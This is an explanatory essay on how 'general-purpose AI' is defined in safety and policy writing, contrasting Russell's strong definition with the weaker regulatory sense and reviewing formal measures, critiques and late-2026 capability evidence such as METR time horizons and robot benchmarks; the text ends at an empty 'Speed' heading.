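# Why general-purpose AI is treated as a separate category in safety and policy

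## What is general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many different kinds of task. Its opposite, narrow or fixed-purpose AI, does only the job its makers trained it for, such as ranking search results or playing chess. People use the term "general-purpose AI" in two senses. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a well-known textbook on AI, uses it in a strong sense, to mean a machine that could quickly learn to do well at anything people can do. Lawmakers and the writers of safety reports mostly use it in a weak sense, to mean models already on the market, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models handle a wide range of tasks, but they don't have to learn quickly or match human performance to count as general-purpose in this sense.

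### Russell's definition, part by part

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines general-purpose AI as AI capable of "quickly learning to perform at a high level in any task environment" in which "humans (or collections of humans) can perform well". A task environment is a job and its setting: what the machine can perceive, what it can do, and what counts as success.

Each phrase in the definition rules something out. Suppose, for example, that a small furniture importer needs someone to handle returns. The job involves reading customers' emails in several languages, looking up orders in a database the owner built himself, applying the firm's refund rules, and judging when a damaged wardrobe is worth collecting. A new clerk of ordinary ability might be good at it within two weeks.

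A chess program may play better than any human, but the phrase "any task environment" excludes it because it only takes in a board position and puts out a move. It can't receive an email, so engineers who wanted it to handle customer returns would have to build a different system.

A translation model gets a little further, since it can turn a Portuguese complaint into English. Engineers might also get it to sort claims tolerably well by training it on several thousand past cases. That would be learning, but the clerk needed perhaps a few dozen cases, so the word "quickly" excludes the translation model. Russell's essay notes that deep learning in 2022 had a similar weakness, needing far more training data than a person typically does to reach the same level.

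A general assistant with the firm's handbook and database access could start within a minute and answer most emails sensibly. But if it keeps approving refunds the owner would refuse, and is no better after a month than on its first day, it also fails, because it doesn't do the job at a "high level". If it reached the clerk's standard in two weeks, it would pass for this job, but would then have to do the same for bookkeeping, plumbing estimates and each further job.

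A system can meet the definition even if it has to learn some of these skills after delivery. No person has all of them either. In *What is AI?*, a World Economic Forum video interview, Russell says that such a system can already do, or very quickly learn to do, any task people do with their intellects, at least as well as humans.

The words in brackets, "or collections of humans", make the definition considerably harder to meet, because no one person can design and build a bridge or run an election. These jobs take specialists, contractors and subcontractors, and Russell's essay describes general-purpose AI as putting the equivalent of an entire organisation at everyone's disposal. A system that met the definition would be more widely capable than any one person, so "human-level AI" is a slightly misleading name for it.

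Russell is not perfectly consistent about whether the definition includes physical work. The 2022 essay describes robots doing surgery and cooking dinner for a hundred guests, but in the interviews he limits the definition to intellectual tasks. He is firmer that the definition does not depend on consciousness. He told CNN in 2023 that whether machines are conscious is irrelevant to whether they endanger humanity.

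He also warns against treating intelligence as a single scale on which machines rise until they pass humans. A search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. Because abilities are so uneven, he does not expect a single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. "High level" therefore has to be judged task by task, which makes the definition hard to turn into a test. Researchers have, however, proposed formal measures of both breadth and speed of learning.

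### An old aim under several names

The aim is about as old as the field. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), which Herbert Simon first delivered as a talk in 1957, he and Allen Newell predicted that in a "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Their prediction did not cover speed of learning, which Russell added.

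*Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, recounts a dispute over Simon and Newell's description of machines that think, learn and create. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use those terms without defining them for machines. Simon and Newell answered that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people.

The name "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, came decades later. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation, but few people noticed. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the term spread by another route. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI and worried that their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Shane Legg,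 who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel adopted it without much enthusiasm.

Russell treats AGI, human-level AI and superintelligent AI as other names for the goal he calls "general-purpose AI". He told the World Economic Forum that he chose that term because it sounds a little less threatening than "superintelligent AI". The drawback is that regulators and safety researchers have since used the same term for something much weaker.

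### The weak sense, and what goes wrong when the two are mixed

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025), the first full edition of the international scientific review of AI risks, defines "general-purpose" in the weak sense, and others have copied its definition. A model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if someone can adapt it to do so. It keeps the label even after a developer has adapted it to a narrower set of tasks. A system is general-purpose if it is based on such a model. The European Union's AI Act builds a legal category on the same idea.

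A model can meet this definition even if it handles only text or works within a single science. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to related work such as predicting how proteins interact or designing new peptides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that borrows the definition, treats self-driving cars as narrow and excludes them from its scope. A self-driving car probably meets a greater variety of situations than AlphaFold 3 does, but the definition is based on the number of tasks a system can perform, and driving counts as one task.

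ChatGPT is general-purpose AI in only one of the two senses. Russell told CNN in 2023 that ChatGPT "is not general purpose AI", though it gave people a taste of it. The 2025 safety report uses ChatGPT as its worked example of a general-purpose AI system. Both statements are correct under the sense each uses, and Russell is a listed contributor to the 2026 edition, which uses the example again.

Readers who confuse the strong and weak definitions of general-purpose AI can make two opposite mistakes. They might hear that general-purpose AI is already in daily use, notice that people are still in charge, and conclude that Russell's worries have been tested and found empty. Or they might read that it is a hypothetical future technology and dismiss laws about it as premature, even though those laws cover products that companies sell today. Arguments based on one definition also don't automatically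 apply to the other. Russell's reasons for expecting general-purpose AI to exceed human ability start from the strong definition, so we can't infer the same about an image generator just because it meets the weak one.

The senses are still connected. Russell said in the same interview that most people in the field see large language models, the text-predicting models behind chatbots, as one piece of the puzzle of general-purpose intelligence, but that nobody yet knew what shape the piece was. Whether present systems are approaching the strong sense is an empirical question that the shared name does not settle.

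### Neighbouring terms

AGI is close in meaning to the strong sense of general-purpose AI. The 2025 safety report warns against confusing it with the weak sense, and describes AGI as a possible future AI that is at least as good as people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Other definitions differ, sometimes by a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, lists eight. One covers systems that can do most economically valuable work. Another, probably the nearest to Russell's, requires systems to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

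The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, when machines could take over every occupation.

Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do, but Russell defines it by what a system can quickly learn to do. He thereby takes a position on a disputed requirement. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineering society, lists human-like efficiency in learning among the requirements that experts disagree about.

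Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Russell also uses the term for general-purpose AI because he expects general-purpose AI to lead to superintelligence, but the concepts differ. A system could in principle learn to do every human job as well as a good professional, but no better. It would meet Russell's definition of general-purpose AI without being superintelligent.

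The terms "foundation model" and "frontier model" belong with the weak sense. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. In practice, the term covers nearly the same models as the weak sense, but it also requires that the training data be broad.

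Neither term has a precise boundary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discusses a test that counts data as broad if they bear on many economically or strategically useful tasks, so a general web crawl would qualify but a set of weather records would not. The paper concludes that none of the approaches it considers is fully satisfying, and that the concepts may be too vague for a legal definition.

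A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is at least as capable as the most advanced models of its day. Because that standard changes over time, a model can stop being a frontier model even if it stays the same.

### How developers build and adapt these models

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. A model's parameters are the numbers, chiefly the strengths of those connections, that determine how it turns an input into an output. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Russell compares a larger model to a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with every link adjustable.

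An algorithm sets these numbers, the model's parameters, during training. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers feed a language model enormous amounts of text and have it predict each next word. After each error, the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. The text already contains the right word, so people don't need to label the data, which makes training on trillions of words feasible. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

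Developers then have two main ways to fit the model to a task. Fine-tuning changes the parameters through further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, or on feedback that rewards good answers. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged, and the model works from instructions or a few examples that the user puts into the input. *A Case for Business Process-Specific Foundation Models* (2022) describes both methods for office work much like the furniture importer's. The owner could fine-tune a model on old returns, or paste the refund rules and a dozen worked cases into the input.

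In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input, came as a surprise. Bommasani and colleagues noted that GPT-3 could do "a passable job" on many tasks that nobody had explicitly trained it for, and *Foundation models in brief* (2022) reports that smaller models with less training data had not shown the ability. It is the closest these models come to a clerk's ability to start a new task quickly. But the model's parameters don't change, so it loses what it picked up when the examples are no longer in its input, unless someone stores them and supplies them again.

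"Agent" has a wide and a narrow meaning. Russell uses it for anything that perceives and acts, including a thermostat. In recent safety writing, it usually means a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer, with extra software that lets it plan, act, check the result and continue with little supervision. The general assistant in the example would need to be an agent in this narrower sense to look up orders and issue refunds.

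Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 estimates that state-of-the-art pretraining used roughly 10 billion times as much compute as in 2010. Training compute excludes the computing a model does once it is in use, which matters more than it used to because many recent gains have come from letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Sarma and colleagues conclude that inputs like training compute are attractive to policymakers because they are comparatively easy to observe, but crude because the same amount of computing can produce models of quite different ability.

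## Can generality and speed of learning be defined precisely?

Russell's definition leaves much to judgement, including how fast counts as "quickly". Two formal definitions are meant to replace that judgement with mathematics. One measures how well an agent performs across every environment a computer could simulate, and the other measures how efficiently a system turns experience into new skill. Critics have since argued that no system, including humans, is general in any meaningful way.

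### A score over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their setup, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but each environment has its own rules for what earns reward. Both chess and guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads fit this pattern.

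They then define an agent's universal intelligence as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
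- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed "reference machine".

Equal weight can't be spread over an infinite set of environments, so some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. They follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Anyone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is applying this principle, since a longer formula fits those four numbers equally well but gives 58 as the next.

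Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125, so the simpler one counts four times as much. Agent X expects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one, while agent Y expects 0.5 and 0.9:

- X: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.2 ≈ 0.119
- Y: 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 0.9 ≈ 0.091

A plain average would put Y ahead, 0.70 to 0.55. With these weights, X scores higher, and would even if Y performed perfectly in the complex environment.

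The formula therefore favours agents that exploit simple patterns wherever they occur. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would outscore it. That ordering matches the ordinary idea of generality, but it is less clear where humans would rank. Legg and Hutter suggest that a human's score might not be especially high compared with some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Performance in real jobs also adds almost nothing to the score. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another has about a millionth of its weight, and describing the job of handling a furniture importer's returns would take far more than 20 extra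 bits.

Not everyone accepts the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for a particular formula. The weighting also depends on the reference machine, because a description that is short on one machine may be longer on another. If the two complexities in the example were 5 and 3 instead of 3 and 5, Y would score higher, by 0.128 to 0.053. Legg and Hutter expect such effects to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, but concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

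Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Finding the shortest program that describes something requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that calculations can approach the true value but never determine it exactly. A practical test can only estimate the score by running the agent in a sample of environments.

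The formula has no separate term for speed of learning. Speed affects V because an agent that is slow to work out an environment's rules misses early rewards. But the formula can't distinguish an agent that learns from one that has an impossibly large table of ready-made answers. Legg and Hutter accept this because they only want to measure how well the agent works.

### Separating learning from stored skill

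Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a system's skill at a task doesn't show how well it generalises. He describes a program that stores every situation it has met with a suitable response, and handles each new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data, the program could master any video game while barely generalising. Developers can therefore increase a system's skill without making it generalise better, either by writing knowledge into it or by giving it more data. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

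A person who plays chess well must have learned to, since nobody is born knowing the rules, so their skill is good evidence that they can learn other things. The same inference fails for a machine. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a chosen scope of tasks. Leaving aside how much each task matters, a task's contribution to the score is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

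Priors are the share of the solution the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is high when the simplest program that did well in training would need many changes to do well afterwards. The system's overall score is the average over all the tasks in scope.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the new clerk and the translation model from the furniture example both reach a skill of 0.8 at handling returns. The task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the clerk needs 0.3 units of experience and the model needs 0.9, the clerk scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0 and the model scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.4, although a test of final skill would rate them equal.

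Chollet also uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure these quantities, so his formula has to be approximated. He offers it as a guide for research and testing, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

For safety purposes, the bigger problem is that the formula penalises prior knowledge. An assistant that already knows nine tenths of the job and learns the rest within a minute would have priors of 0.9 and at most 0.1 left to generalise, so its score couldn't exceed 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 1.0 = 0.08. Yet it would be doing the job long before the clerk. Russell's definition doesn't penalise prior knowledge, and neither should anyone assessing what a system could do next week. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how a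 system will handle work that neither it nor its developers have seen before.

His work also exposes an ambiguity in the word "quickly", which can mean with few examples or in little time. OpenAI Five needed an enormous amount of practice, but computers can run many games at once, much faster than people play. Time is the relevant measure for estimating how soon a machine could take over a job. The number of examples matters more where practice is slow, scarce or dangerous, as in surgery.

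The definition is also unclear about who has to do the learning. If engineers have to retrain a model for every new job, they are doing some of it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) separates coverage, the range of tasks a system can handle, from autonomy of adaptation, whether it can take on a new task without a person retuning it. Large pretrained models do very well on coverage, but people still have to choose the prompts, the information to retrieve and the settings for fine-tuning. Kriuk would measure adaptivity by how few such settings people have to choose. This is only a rough proxy, because a system with no settings could still learn slowly.

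### The objection that nothing is general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, dismissed the whole concept of general intelligence on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He and three co-authors set out the case in a February 2026 paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that evolution specialised humans for surviving in the physical world, and that people seem general only because they define generality by what people can do. It concludes that humans in general are bad at chess, because ordinary computers now play far better than Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player ever.

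Chollet cites experiments that support this view of humans. In these studies, people found near-optimal solutions to small puzzles where the goal was the shortest route through a set of points. When asked for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is to go to the farthest point each time.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to do tasks from the outset or learn to do them, and by the scope of those tasks. The scope can be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They also require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable. The table shows how they judge four definitions, including those of OpenAI's charter and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

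| Definition | Doing or learning | Scope | Main fault, according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Doing | Anything computable | Not feasible |
| Chollet | Learning | What humans can do | Not consistent |
| Hassabis | Doing | Cognitive tasks humans can do | Not consistent |
| OpenAI's charter | Doing | Most economically valuable work | Not assessable |

Russell's definition belongs with Chollet's, among those based on learning and what humans can do, so the matching objection would be that it is inconsistent to use the word "general" when the definition is limited to human tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues answer the complaint that this is mere semantics by saying that the wrong word can lead a field to aim at the wrong goal. That may be true of a research programme, but renaming Russell's category would not change which systems belong to it or what they could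 do.

### No free lunch

The charge of infeasibility is more serious and rests largely on the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a forecaster sees whether Monday and Tuesday are sunny or rainy and has to predict Wednesday's weather. There are eight possible three-day sequences. A forecaster who always predicts a repeat of Tuesday is right in four of them, and so is one who always predicts the opposite. The same is true of any other rule, because a sunny or a rainy Wednesday can follow any Monday and Tuesday. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no forecaster can beat a coin toss.

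David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with equal weight on each. Goldfeder and colleagues infer from this that no single method can be best at everything. They add that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

The usual reply to the theorem is that real-world problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. If each day's weather matches the previous day's 80% of the time, a forecaster who predicts a repeat is right 80% of the time, while one who predicts the opposite is right only 20% of the time. Legg and Hutter give this reply, since their formula gives simple environments more weight. Chollet agrees that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample, but adds that any learner has to make assumptions about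 the world, and that people learn fast because their inborn assumptions suit it.

The energy argument has a similar weakness, because it treats tasks as if they had nothing in common. A clerk who learns to read complaints about wardrobes has also learned most of what it takes to read complaints about tables. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Specialists may still beat generalists at particular jobs, which is relevant to whether to build specialised systems instead. However, Russell's definition requires only high performance on tasks that people already do well, so neither argument shows that it is impossible to meet.

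According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis instead replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every computable environment. He argued that human brains are general in a weaker sense, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

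Hassabis is right that general and universal intelligence differ, but his version of generality is too weak for Russell's purpose. With unlimited time and memory, even a program that tries every possible answer could solve a great many problems, and nobody would say that it learns quickly. The rejoinder to Hassabis is also flawed, because nobody has any reason to solve most of the possible problems it counts. Russell's definition falls between the two positions because it limits both the learning time and the range of tasks.

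The proposed replacement for AGI, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is also close to it. SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They keep the fast learning and the human range of tasks, but raise the required standard from performing well to outperforming people. A system that met their definition and adapted quickly would also meet Russell's. They don't define "utility", so it is unclear which tasks beyond human ability count. They argue against the word "general" and against building one system for everything, but give no reason to think that the systems Russell worries about are impossible.

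### Whether AGI is relative to a choice of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that the term "AGI" has no meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance and a resource budget. It also claims that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI, and that forecasts of AGI's arrival are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks. It is reasonable to ask for these details, but the paper's proofs support much weaker conclusions than the ones it draws.

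To prove that AGI is relative, Majumdar takes an agent that does well at one task and badly at another. The agent qualifies as AGI if only the first task counts, and fails if only the second does. This is true, but each case involves only one task, so the comparison has little to do with generality. The same reasoning would imply that there are no good all-round cooks, because a judge could test each cook only on a dish they make badly.

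The proof does not support the claim about tiny changes. Suppose the definition lets an agent fail 5% of tasks, and the agent currently fails none. The proof shifts probability onto a task that the agent can't do, and the shift has to exceed 5% before the agent stops meeting the definition. An agent that already failed 4.9% of tasks could stop meeting it after a very small shift, but any test with a pass mark has borderline cases like this.

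Another theorem is meant to rule out robustness, the ability to keep performing well when tasks change slightly. According to Majumdar, a guarantee of robustness fails if some change makes the agent noticeably worse on any nonzero share of tasks. But if the guarantee allows the agent to get noticeably worse on 5% of tasks, and the change has that effect on only 1%, the guarantee holds. The proof therefore works only for a guarantee that allows no failures.

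Majumdar also applies Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, to show that no program could correctly decide for every possible agent whether it is an AGI. People can still gather good evidence about a particular system. Engineers test calculators, for example, even though the same theorem rules out a perfect checker of whether programs add numbers correctly.

Generality can also be defined without choosing how often each task comes up, by requiring success on every task in the set. Majumdar accepts that this is well defined but sets it aside, partly because adding one impossible task would disqualify every system. Russell's wording avoids that problem because it covers "any" task environment, but only those where humans can perform well. It is still strict, since a system that could learn every human job except one would not count.

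### How much precision a safety category needs

Defining a safety category doesn't require measuring intelligence with a single number. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which no single factor captures and which has limits, since even the fittest person couldn't survive on Venus. Doctors and coaches still find the concept of fitness useful.

For many arguments about risk, it is enough to say that one system is more general than another. That comparison depends on the weights only when each system is better at something. X and Y changed places when the reference machine changed because each was better in one environment. An agent that scored 0.95 in both would beat them under any weighting. Similarly, if one system learns every job that another can learn, and learns each of them faster, it is more general however much each job counts.

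Safety guarantees need more precision, and Majumdar is right to demand it there. A developer who promises that a system will cause harm in fewer than one in a thousand tasks has to say which tasks, because the rate for routine emails is a poor guide to the rate for requests from people trying to misuse the system. Companies need to be able to check for themselves whether a legal duty applies to them, which usually means using a stand-in for generality that is easier to measure.

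A test for a concept should not become its definition. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if "general" meant passing a fixed list of tests, developers could train a system just to pass those tests. It is safer to keep the broad concept and replace tests when they no longer measure it well.

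We could make Russell's definition precise enough for most purposes by specifying the range of occupations, the standard of performance and the time allowed for learning. It might, for example, cover any system that can learn 95% of human occupations to the standard of a competent professional, at least as quickly as a human trainee, without engineers rebuilding it for each one. The 95% threshold is arbitrary, but people could at least argue about it. It wouldn't mark the point where danger begins, since a system that could learn 94% of occupations would pose nearly the same risks.

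## How close are current systems to learning any human task quickly?

The best AI models of late 2026 can do a very wide range of intellectual work, and they pick up some new tasks after one or two attempts. They are much worse at handling physical objects, and they lose most of what they learn on a job unless something outside the model stores it. Researchers need separate tests for breadth of ability, level of performance and speed of learning, and their tests for speed of learning are the weakest.

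### Breadth

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists built from over a century of results on ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 would count as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

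| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Neither model could reliably store new information from recent experience. The test questions include naming a person the model met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. The furniture importer would have to explain the refund rules every morning to a clerk with this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "amnesia". They warn that a system could score 90 overall and still be badly impaired by it, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

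The totals are out of date, since companies and independent testers have moved on to much stronger models. Newer scores are hard to find, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the ones from 2025. It also points out that the ten abilities omit six physical or sensory domains, including touch, smell and motor skill. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills deliberately, because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

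Their human baseline is a description of a well-educated adult, and graders judge whether a model meets it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a stricter comparison, in which people and AI systems get the same tasks, instructions and tools. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each of ten faculties, researchers would report what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of these adults on each one.

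The paper illustrates this method only with hypothetical systems, so it doesn't show how any real model performs. It also identifies large gaps in the available tests for attention, social cognition, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and learning, the faculty that matters most to Russell's definition.

Robot tests provide some of the missing evidence on physical work. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis connected general-purpose language models to a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model got five practice episodes per task, then ten scored episodes in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

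OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The published results don't compare the models with people, but most adults can easily load a washing machine.

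A second simulated test had similarly mixed results. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading language models followed instructions and understood space better than software built specially for robots. All four did worse than a specialist system at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly and couldn't lift it until the testers told it to hold the handles.

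These weaknesses may not last long. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and counts the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground sells evaluations, so it has an interest in the subject, but its figures also show that the best system still falls short of 80% on most of the tasks.

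How much this counts against current systems depends on whether general-purpose AI has to do physical work, a question Russell raised that remains unsettled. If it does, their inability to do laundry is enough to disqualify them. If the definition covers only intellectual tasks, lack of breadth is no longer their main obstacle.

### Level

The best-known measure of capability level is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to the results and read off the length at which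 success falls to 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish in minutes.

The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

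The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But people differ a lot in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as that spread would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

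Long tasks are a particular problem because few people have time to attempt them. Ajeya Cotra of METR notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. When METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best models had also nearly exhausted METR's old set of tasks, so METR has since added harder ones.

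The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily after that. Difficulty therefore increased much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in time.

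A bigger limitation for Russell's purposes is that most of METR's tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster recent progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

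METR's newer tests support that caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Company data also suggest that everyday work is harder than the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Other people extrapolated those projections from METR's results, so some of the gap could come from the extrapolation. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon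 as the ability to do any three-day job.

In the returns job at the furniture importer, hardly any email takes the clerk more than ten minutes, so every task is far shorter than the time horizon of the best models. The difficult part is doing hundreds of them consistently while learning what this particular owner wants, and a time horizon doesn't measure that.

### Speed

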